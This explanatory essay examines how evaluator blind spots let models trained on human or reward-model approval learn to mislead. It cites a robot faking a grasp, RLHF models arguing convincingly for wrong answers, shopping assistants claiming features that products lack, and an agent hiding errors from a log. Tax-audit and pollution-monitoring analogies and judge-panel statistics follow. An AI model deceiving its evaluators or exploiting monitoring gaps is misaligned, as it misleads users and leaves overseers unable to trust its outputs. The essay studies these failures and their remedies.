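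People who review AI outputs may not miss more errors when errors are rare. The effect is stronger when people learn after every decision whether they were right, and reviewers of AI outputs often can't find out. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without such feedback. Rarity had the opposite effect there, and people included more borderline cases in the rare category. Deciding whether an answer is misleading may be closer to sorting than to searching a suitcase. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

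### Faults nobody is looking for

People can also miss something large because they are looking for something else. In an experiment described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last set of scans included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

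*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews such cases and concludes that most of the medical studies don't clearly separate this effect from other reasons for missing things. The cause matters less than the pattern for predicting which faults get through. In one of the paper's examples, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients. The scans were the same, so the misses depended on what the readers were looking for.

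A checklist for reviewers could have the same effect. Someone checking AI-written code for security flaws might not notice that it also deletes a test. But a reviewer who notices one such surprise will look for others, as a radiologist would after spotting a gorilla in a scan. A learner that put the same surprise in every answer would therefore soon lose its advantage with human readers, though not with a reward model.

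### What a learner could use

A learner can't exploit a lapse of attention or a rater's changing opinion of "Hello", because nothing in its output determines when they occur. But it controls how confident it sounds, how long it writes and whether it keeps to its earlier claims, and it can do these things on almost any prompt. The theory predicts that a trick will spread under these conditions. The learner could also drift towards errors that take effort to check, because people seem to miss these repeatedly. A single answer can't produce the effect of rarity, because it can't make faults rare, but training as a whole can.

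In the clearest case, from Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers reported no factual errors in 92.9% of the cautious answers and 97.8% of the authoritative ones, although the researchers found errors in twice as many of the authoritative answers. A learner judged only on reported errors would therefore get more approval for the authoritative tone, even though it was less accurate. Real raters also weigh other things, but in the same study assertiveness was positively correlated with overall quality scores (0.68).

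No model in these studies learned from the people who judged it. The researchers chose the tones, the swaps and the gorilla, so we can't tell from the results whether a model trained on human judgments would learn to exploit the same weaknesses or others that nobody has thought to test. We also can't tell how confident such a model could sound before readers began to distrust it.

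## Do models trained on human approval learn to exploit human blind spots?

A simulated robot gave an early sign that models trained on human approval can learn to exploit human blind spots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They trained a reward model to predict the answers and trained an agent on its scores. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

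The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) notes. Any evaluator would probably have approved the fake, and approved it again on a second viewing, which makes the error a blind spot rather than noise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for noise by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If people otherwise answered perfectly, the better clip would still win 95% of comparisons, and the robot would take a little longer to learn to grasp. The camera angle instead made one kind of failure look like success. A robot that can't yet grasp fails at nearly every genuine attempt, so by the condition for a trick to spread, evaluators would have had to catch nearly every fake to stop this trick.

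OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Without the lines, the evaluators would have repeated the mistake in any further comparisons from the same angle.

More comparisons did help when the reward model had learned only part of what correct comparisons implied. In a side experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, from a program with access to the true score. The learner sometimes ended up playing Pong without losing points or scoring any, in endless identical rallies. Fresh comparisons during training corrected this. A learner can therefore exploit errors in a reward model that the evaluator supplying the comparisons does not share.

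The evidence for the grasping case is one short animation, and OpenAI doesn't report how often evaluators were fooled. Human errors elsewhere in the project looked more like noise. On the paper's simulated robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. In a reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem (34 on average).

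No humans judged the models' outputs during training. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models to score the outputs, each in a separate run. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study, and the other on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used a simple rule instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Under the rule, a program was therefore approved if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. Whether a program was actually correct had a correlation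 of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Each task used 250 questions. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer with the passage on screen. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

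| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after (%) | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| False acceptances, before and after (%) | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false acceptance rate rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 on programming. After training with the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time.

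Random errors can't explain why evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. If their errors had nothing to do with what the answers contained, the rate would have stayed the same, so their verdicts must have depended on something about the wrong answers that training had changed. Wen and colleagues calculated both rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions isn't the reason. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

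The evaluators' comments suggest that after training, the model argued consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Before training, it had sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the mistake. People in Recchia and colleagues' study often caught a model's mistakes through contradictions like these.

The trained model's faulty programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators tended to look first for lines that crash on unusual inputs, and these programs contained fewer of them. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

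Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. Those models answered correctly more often, and false acceptances rose much less, so the flawed reward probably caused most of the effect.

### Stories cut short

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment. They used the original code with the general reward model, and reward again rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each favored one letter, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even before this training, the original team's model had answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

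They traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which kept only 482 tokens of each one, although the passages averaged about 5,000. Llama 2, the model in training, could read at most 4,096 tokens, so the stories needed some cutting, but not nearly this much. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened versions, it judged that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92 to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

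The reward models received even less information. They saw the question, the two answers and the learner's argument, but none of the story. The learner usually couldn't determine which answer was right, and the reward model couldn't check, so the main thing the learner could improve was how convincing its argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the learner and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the learner reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, though the training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.

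The corrected run changed several things at once, so they tried another that kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story had helped. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the information was still missing. This doesn't fit their statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original setup. The choice of model or the prompts must also have mattered.

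Flat accuracy doesn't rule out misleading answers either. In the original experiment, correctness barely changed, and it was the human study that showed the answers had become more misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that study, so we don't know whether their corrected model's remaining mistakes were any easier to spot. They also didn't rerun the task-specific reward model, even though it had produced the largest rise in false acceptances and also lacked the story. They had a small academic budget, and a single run took eight specialised processors about three days.

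They also did not do a corrected run for programming. They found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense, hard-to-read programs. These flaws weaken the programming result, but less than the flaws in the reading task weaken the reading result, because most of the problem descriptions were intact and the two tests partly checked whether the program worked. However, the programming result depends on only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, and the average increase was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

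The original authors replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose. They argued that real evaluators don't have time to check a long article, and that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts, even if the leading ones can. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

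Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the earlier research had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the missing information. The paper's appendix does omit the passage from its list of the reward model's inputs. But it also omits the passage from the learner's inputs, and the learner did get part of it, so readers could hardly have worked out what the reward model was given.

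The reply is right that inspectors often lack time. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passages in this task, and the evaluators had three. But this justifies only the use of weak evaluators. It doesn't justify withholding the evidence from the model, because a model with the full story can win approval by answering correctly, as happened in the corrected run.

### An inspector without the evidence

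In the grasping case, the missing depth information hid one kind of failure. A reward model without the story has a blind spot that covers the whole task, because it can't recognise any wrong answer as wrong unless the argument is implausible in itself. The same applies to any inspector who lacks the information needed to judge the answers.

*J* is then close to zero for equally plausible arguments, so being right earns almost no extra approval. The learner instead learns whatever else raises approval, such as confidence or fluency. Someone who approves an AI's summary of a contract without opening the contract is in the same position, however closely they read the summary.

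*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges the work from a log. The agent can run a command that keeps error messages out of the log, so an empty log could mean that nothing went wrong or that the agent hid an error. The person's verdict depends on how likely they think it is that the agent hid an error. Someone who never considers that possibility will approve every hidden failure and mark down an agent that leaves its errors visible.

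### Simulated customers and real ones

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants on 1,200 shopping scenarios in which the assistant could see the product details and the customer could not. The customer wanted a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. Each scenario had three versions: the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it.

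| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not stated | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

After training for customer satisfaction, the assistant claimed in most cases that the product had the feature, regardless of the information available to it. It still seemed to have the facts, since its answers to multiple-choice questions about the products reflected them, but its claims to customers followed them much less closely.

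The assistants came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by the same lead authors. During training, the language model Llama-3.1-70B, rather than people, played the customers and chose the conversations it preferred. A language model also classified the assistants' claims. People took part in *Machine Bullshit* mainly to check another AI judge, which labelled rhetorical tricks such as vague wording and misleading half-truths. That judge matched the human majority 70 to 90% of the time, although people agreed poorly with one another.

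*RLHS* includes a test in which 200 real people shopped with one of two assistants. One assistant was trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Participants at first rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product met their needs, the rating of the assistant trained on immediate ratings dropped to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Of the participants who used the first assistant, 64% regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second.

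An assistant that had learned to please a simulated customer also misled real ones, who had the same blind spot because they couldn't see the product details either. The study didn't include the untrained assistant, so we can't tell how much training increased people's approval. Participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers, so they had little chance to probe, whereas a shopper outside the study could look up a television's resolution in a minute.

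### Correct verdicts that teach the wrong thing

A model can also learn a fault when the inspector makes no mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to respond to certain prompts with either good answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or bad answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But the better answers usually contained the word, so in 41.2% of comparisons the higher-ranked answer mentioned "AI" and the other didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%.

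A reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of new pairs with similar content. Further training on its scores increased the learner's use of the word from 19.4% of answers to nearly all of them. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers also increased brand promotion, sexist claims and statements about self-preservation when Hahm and colleagues had tied those to quality in the same way.

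To check that GPT-4.1's preferences resembled human ones, 20 people went through 1,000 prompts between them and picked the best and worst of four answers to each. In 36.1% of cases the best answer mentioned AI and the worst didn't, while the reverse was true in 1.3%. No model was trained on these people's choices, but such training would probably have taught it the same habit of mentioning AI.

A person who prefers a helpful answer with an odd word in it to a harmful answer without one has judged correctly, so this isn't a human blind spot in the usual sense. The error arises when the reward model learns to reward the word as well as the helpfulness. Training can therefore produce something that looks like exploitation of people even though nobody was fooled. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the word no longer spread. They leave open whether such a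 strong link between quality and an unwanted habit occurs in ordinary training.

### Approval from users

Some evidence comes from a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after training on users' clicks had probably made the model more flattering. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the reading experiment, but they accept that training on user feedback has led models to mislead people in practice. They consider feedback from paid annotators importantly different.

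We have good reason to expect annotators and users to differ. An annotator has instructions to check the answer and usually has no personal stake in it. A user who asks whether a business plan is good may enjoy hearing that it is, and clicks on an answer long before finding out whether the plan works. The click may accurately report what the user liked, and it becomes a false acceptance only when a developer treats it as a sign that the answer was good.

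The case is limited as evidence because it involves a single withdrawn update, and the effect of the clicks can't be separated from that of everything else in its training. The blind spot was also incomplete, since some expert testers had sensed a problem.

### People, or a model that imitates them

Wen and colleagues and *RLHS* both provide good evidence that the tricks a model learns by training against a stand-in for human evaluators can also fool real people. Faulty programs often passed the programmers' own tests, even though those tests played no part in training. Not every weakness of a reward model carries over in this way, since a person would soon notice an endless Pong rally, for example. It seems to happen when people and their stand-in share a weakness, such as when both rely on a few simple tests or neither can see the product details.

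Much less evidence covers models that train on people's verdicts and then fool people. The grasping hand is a clear example but comes with no figures, and the GPT-4o update affected many people but had no controlled comparison. Together with the theory, these cases make it likely that such exploitation happens, but they don't show how common it is when annotators have enough time and information.

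The 24-point rise in false acceptances isn't a good estimate for ordinary training, because the learner usually had no way to answer correctly. The corrected run suggests that a learner will often improve by answering correctly more often when it can. But even a capable model with complete information will face problems it can't solve, and there a convincing wrong answer may again be the easiest way to get approval.

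## Field evidence from audits and scheduled monitoring

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the inspector, and the learner adapted over a single training run. Governments have carried out tax audits and pollution monitoring for decades, with large sums at stake, so the people and firms they inspect have had time to learn what inspectors miss. But nobody has a full record of the correct answers, so to find out what an inspector missed, researchers need information that the inspector didn't have.

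### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually audits people it suspects, but it also audits a random sample to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 105,167 of these random audits for tax years 2006 to 2013. Across most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had left out 4 to 5% of their true income. In the top 0.01%, they found only 0.6% missing.

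The IRS's ordinary audits suggest that its random audits found little evasion among the very rich because auditors missed it, not because the very rich were unusually honest. The ordinary audits covered about 17% of the top 0.01% in an average year, and auditors recommended $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits, which should reflect the whole group, implied less than 0.05%. Chance may explain part of the difference, because the random sample included few people this rich, but some taxpayers' later disclosures are more direct evidence that auditors missed evasion.

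### What taxpayers disclosed later

In 2008, the US government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. It took legal action against foreign banks, which handed over client records, and it let people who disclosed their accounts pay penalties and avoid criminal prosecution. Guyton and colleagues checked whether people who disclosed accounts had already been through a random audit. Of those who first reported a foreign account between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been randomly audited. Auditors had flagged a failure to report in fewer than five of those cases.

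This is partly because the audits did not specifically cover foreign accounts before tax year 2009. Even after they did, auditors examined 41 people who had not yet disclosed accounts in tax havens and again flagged fewer than five. Foreign banks did not yet routinely report Americans' accounts to the IRS, and in at least 78% of 178 prosecuted cases, the owner hid behind an offshore company or trust. An auditor who asked about foreign accounts probably had little evidence besides the taxpayer's answer.

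These numbers are small, and they may exaggerate the miss rate because anyone caught by an audit would have stopped hiding the account and so would not appear among the later disclosures. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared in those disclosures, a far larger share than auditors flagged in the full random sample. The disclosures also cover only some of the people who hid money abroad.

### Whose books the auditors opened

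Auditors also missed income that people earned through private companies. Many US companies pay no corporate income tax. Their profits "pass through" to the owners, who report them on their own tax returns. An auditor could check that an owner had copied the company's figure correctly, but rarely checked whether the figure was right. Auditors found that 4.6% of pass-through business income was unreported, compared with 36.7% of business income for people who ran a business in their own name, whose accounts the auditors did examine.

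The IRS also audited 4,515 randomly chosen S corporations, a common type of pass-through company, for 2003 and 2004. The examiners came from the same division as those who audited individuals, but this time they examined the companies' books. They found that 19.5% of net business income was unreported, which Guyton and colleagues estimated was about five times what the individual audits had detected. The income missed by the individual audits matters most at the top of the income distribution, where up to half of income comes from pass-through companies.

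Even these company audits may have had a blind spot. Among large companies whose owners were in the top 0.1%, detected under-reporting fell to about 5%. But high-income owners of large companies were also the most likely to disclose using an insurance scheme in which a company pays deductible premiums to an offshore insurer that its owner also controls. The IRS reviewed the disclosed schemes and judged most of them abusive. Guyton and colleagues therefore treat the 19.5% as a lower bound.

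### Random selection does not make errors random

The IRS drew names by lottery, so no taxpayer could count on being left out. The selection was as unpredictable as the timing of a surprise visit in Calvo and Wellisz's model. But the auditors followed similar procedures each time and kept missing the same kinds of evasion. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) point out in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that the limits of the data come from the audit procedures, not the random selection.

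A developer who draws AI outputs at random for human review is in the same position. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many outputs the reviewers would reject if they read them all, but not of how many are faulty. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a fixed cost of concealment, which is trivial relative to a large fortune. It is incurred once, like the clerk's effort in learning to guess plausibly. Very rich people also face more audits, which gives them more reason to pay for concealment.

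### Correcting for what auditors miss

The IRS corrects its official estimates of unreported income for what auditors miss, using a method called detection-controlled estimation. The method compares auditors with one another. If some find much more than others, and the IRS assigns cases more or less at random, the others must be missing something. Statisticians then estimate what the audits would have found if the best auditors had done them all. The correction raises the estimate of unreported income from 3.8% to 10.7% of true income.

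In an example from Reck and colleagues, one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the other nine each find 20% of it, so on average they find 28%. Multiplying the amount found by about 3.6 gives the true total. If taxpayers also hide an equal amount in foreign accounts that no auditor can trace, then for every $100 of ordinary evasion, the auditors still find $28 and the correction still gives $100, but the true total is $200.

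The correction works for evasion that some auditors find and others overlook, whether through a lapse or a personal blind spot. It assumes that the best auditors miss nothing. It can't account for evasion that every auditor misses, because it relies on differences between auditors.

Guyton and colleagues therefore estimated the missing income from outside evidence. In the random audits, the top 1% of earners accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding offshore and pass-through evasion raised this share by 9 to 33 percentage points, depending on the assumptions.

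| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American wealth in tax havens, 2007 | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Share of it hidden from the IRS (%) | 85 | 95 | 100 |
| Yearly taxable return on it (%) | 4.65 | 6 | 11 |
| Pass-through business income unreported (%) | 19.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income (%) | 20.7 | 33.0 | 44.2 |

The low estimate is cautious because it assumes that the company audits caught everything. A range this wide is typical when measuring a blind spot, because outside evidence can show that one exists long before anyone can say how large it is.

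Guyton and colleagues limit their claim to the audit procedures of 2006 to 2013, and they think better procedures might find more evasion. They also count honest mistakes as evasion and accept the auditors' view of what the law required, although taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute more than half of the extra tax auditors recommend. Foreign institutions began reporting Americans' accounts in 2014, which has probably shrunk the offshore blind spot, but the audit rate for pass-through companies fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about one in 2,000.

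### The dispute over the size of the correction

*Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) finds that top income shares are lower and have risen less since 1980 than other studies of tax data suggest. This result depends partly on who receives unreported income. According to Guyton and colleagues, Auten and Splinter assume that the top 1% has received a constant share of this income, about 18%. Guyton and colleagues estimate the share at 21.9% to 39.4% when they include the official correction.

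In 2021, Auten and Splinter objected that an earlier version of the tax study overstated evasion at the top. That version multiplied all detected evasion of a given kind by the same factor. Auten and Splinter argued that a taxpayer with a lot of detected evasion had probably faced a thorough auditor, so little remained undetected. Reck and colleagues replied that taxpayers with little detected evasion had probably faced a weak auditor and needed a larger factor, so the original method could either overstate or understate evasion at the top. But when they tried Auten and Splinter's alternative, estimated evasion in the top 1% fell, and they conceded that their own estimates might be too high at the very top. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter never disputed that random audits miss much of the evasion there.

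In a reply quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Auten and Splinter defended their approach by saying that it fits estimates from audit data. This is a reasonable test for evasion that auditors can find, but it can't show how much evasion they missed, because an estimate with the same blind spot as the audits would fit them best.

The effect on measured inequality is modest either way. John Iselin and Daniel Reck, whose abstract appears in The Unassuming Economist's *Misreported Income and the Dynamics of Income Inequality*, estimate that including misreported income adds 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points to the change in the top 1%'s share of pre-tax national income between 1962 and 2019. The figure is −0.3 points using Auten and Splinter's approach and 0.6 using the approach of Piketty, Saez and Zucman, whose work Auten and Splinter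 set out to revise. Reck and Zucman also co-wrote the tax study, so the people on one side of this dispute overlap.

### Air that was cleaner every sixth day

Air pollution monitors can have a blind spot on the days they don't run. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses them to decide whether a county meets national limits on fine particles in the air. Failing can mean costly controls for factories and lost highway funding for the state. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician must fetch, so to save money the EPA let some run only every sixth day, on dates it published a year ahead. Even if the readings on those dates were perfectly accurate, the monitors recorded nothing on the five days in between.

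In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked, in squares ten kilometres wide. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

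The effect was much larger than average where a county had something to lose. The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. There was also no six-day pattern around monitors that ran daily, or around monitors that ran every sixth day but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit to enforce.

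Zou also studied 490 sites where six-day monitoring ended. The pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days had been about 2.1%, and it closed after the monitors shut down because the air on the formerly monitored days got dirtier. Polluters had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days, not moving it to other days. This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the tax data, because rich people may own companies and foreign accounts for reasons unrelated to audits, but it's hard to think of another reason for the air to improve on the days when a monitor is running.

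Local governments may have contributed to the gap. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that such warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so most of the gap must have other causes. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers were especially likely to have large gaps, possibly because those plants often have spare capacity and can easily shift production.

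### The Inspector General's report

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) repeated the comparison with data from 2014 to 2020. The table shows how much dirtier the air was when monitors were off.

| Monitoring schedule | Zou | EPA Office of Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | No six-day pattern | About 4% |
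| Every third day | Under 0.3%, not significant | About 9% |
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |

The first row compares different things. Zou looked for a six-day pattern around monitors that ran daily, while the Inspector General's staff looked at days when such a monitor was off, such as for maintenance. The staff warned that a local agency could schedule maintenance for days when it expected bad air, but they found no case of this.

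The disagreement about monitors that run every third day is harder to explain. The EPA Office of Inspector General's figures come from a simpler analysis that did not adjust for weather, season or location, or exclude wildfires. Its pollution estimates also came from a model that combined satellite data with readings from monitors on the ground, so they were less independent than Zou's. The office acknowledges that the simple method and the wildfires may have made its estimates less accurate.

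Its site-by-site results are more persuasive. Of 423 sites with intermittent monitoring, 151 (35.7%) had significantly dirtier air when the monitor was off and only 17 had significantly cleaner air. Among 609 sites with daily monitoring, the numbers were 22 and 24, which shows little sign of a general pattern. The office stressed that its results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share them with the office.

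The EPA stopped posting the schedule publicly in December 2024 and now sends it to state and local agencies and others who need it. This may not achieve much, because Zou's evidence on warnings points to local governments, which still receive the schedule, and anyone who learns one date can work out the rest if the cycle stays regular. The number of sites with the problem is also shrinking as continuous automatic monitors replace the filters. Intermittent sites fell from 58% of the total in 2014 to 20% in 2023.

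Choosing the days at random and keeping them secret would also close this kind of gap, although Zou notes that it would be hard to organise around technicians' visits. It would not have helped the tax audits, which were already random. New information from banks and the owners exposed the foreign accounts.

### Evaders who know what they are doing

People who hide money in offshore companies know what auditors look for, or pay advisers who do. A factory manager can read a monitoring schedule and plan around it before any monitor has recorded a violation. By contrast, a model in training finds a blind spot only by producing outputs that fall in it, so an inspection schedule doesn't affect its behavior unless the schedule has affected its inputs or scores.

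The factory also has a reason to pollute that is unrelated to the monitor, since it is cheaper not to limit emissions. The learner in the earlier model has no such incentive. If a developer approves every answer on days when nobody checks, all answers score the same on those days, and training does not push the learner in either direction. A period without checks therefore leaves the learner's faults unchanged, whereas approving a particular kind of fault can make it spread.

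Concealment is also riskier for people than for models. Many owners of foreign accounts came forward because they feared prosecution for what they had done years earlier. A model's training is over by the time anyone discovers the fault, and the discovery has no effect on the model unless the developer retrains it.

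## Tests of remedies

A developer can deal with an inspector's errors during training, but the remedy has to fit the kind of error. More checks, larger penalties and repeated votes work on random misses, because a second inspector will probably catch a fault that the first missed by chance. If every inspector has the same blind spot, the developer needs outside information, such as the true answer or a document none of them had opened.

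### The arithmetic of panels

Suppose three inspectors read every output and each misses 30% of the faults. All three miss only 2.7% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if their misses are independent, but if they share a blind spot, all three miss every fault in it. Most real panels probably fall between these two cases. The middle row of the table assumes that a fifth of the faults lie in a shared blind spot and that each inspector misses one in eight of the others at random.

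| How the misses overlap | One inspector misses (%) | A majority misses (%) | All three miss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 21.6 | 2.7 |
| A fifth of faults in a shared blind spot | 30 | 23.4 | 20.2 |
| Identical | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The last column assumes that the developer rejects an output whenever any inspector objects, which also rejects more good work. If each inspector wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, the panel rejects 27%. A majority vote rejects only 2.8% of good outputs but catches fewer faults. With independent errors, both rules raise *J* above a single inspector's 0.60, to 0.70 if one objection is enough and 0.76 under majority vote. In the middle row, extra inspectors can never bring the misses below 20%, and a learner trained on the panel's verdicts could drift towards the faults that every inspector misses.

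### Nine judges, two votes

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large panels, so researchers have measured how much their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine leading models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

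*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8% and far below the 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and judges from different developers were almost as similar as judges from the same one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because of shared weights, data and training processes.

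Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. Two other measures, which compare the panel with the full spread of human answers, put it at 2.3 to 6.5 human labels. Choosing judges for their differences helped more than adding judges. In panels of the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced one or two with less accurate models that made different mistakes. One measure of the panel's effective size rose by 25 to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so luck may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

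### Panels of people

People's errors seem to overlap less than the models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. By the formula above, nine people would be worth 3.9 to 5.5 votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison favors people, though, because the answer key is a human majority, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct.

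A fact-checking trial avoids part of this problem by using more careful raters for the answer key. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

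Results from breast screening are similar. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a second radiologist raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. If the two readers' misses had been independent and either one's suspicion had been enough, they would have found 87%. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, because the actual pairs settled disagreements by discussion and may have dismissed some correct suspicions. Two of the eight radiologists were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* found that a second reader helped detect lung nodules but detection software helped more. Both results suggest that how a second reader differs from the first matters more than simply having one.

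### Panels under pressure from a learner

A panel that works on ordinary outputs may do worse when something is searching for outputs it overrates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple form of search, in which a model writes *N* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If one judge's errors have variance σ², the variance of the panel's average error is

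*v* = σ² / (number of effective votes).

They prove that the panel overrates the chosen answer by at most √(2*v* ln *N*) on average, ignoring any error that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. The chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice that amount. The proof assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

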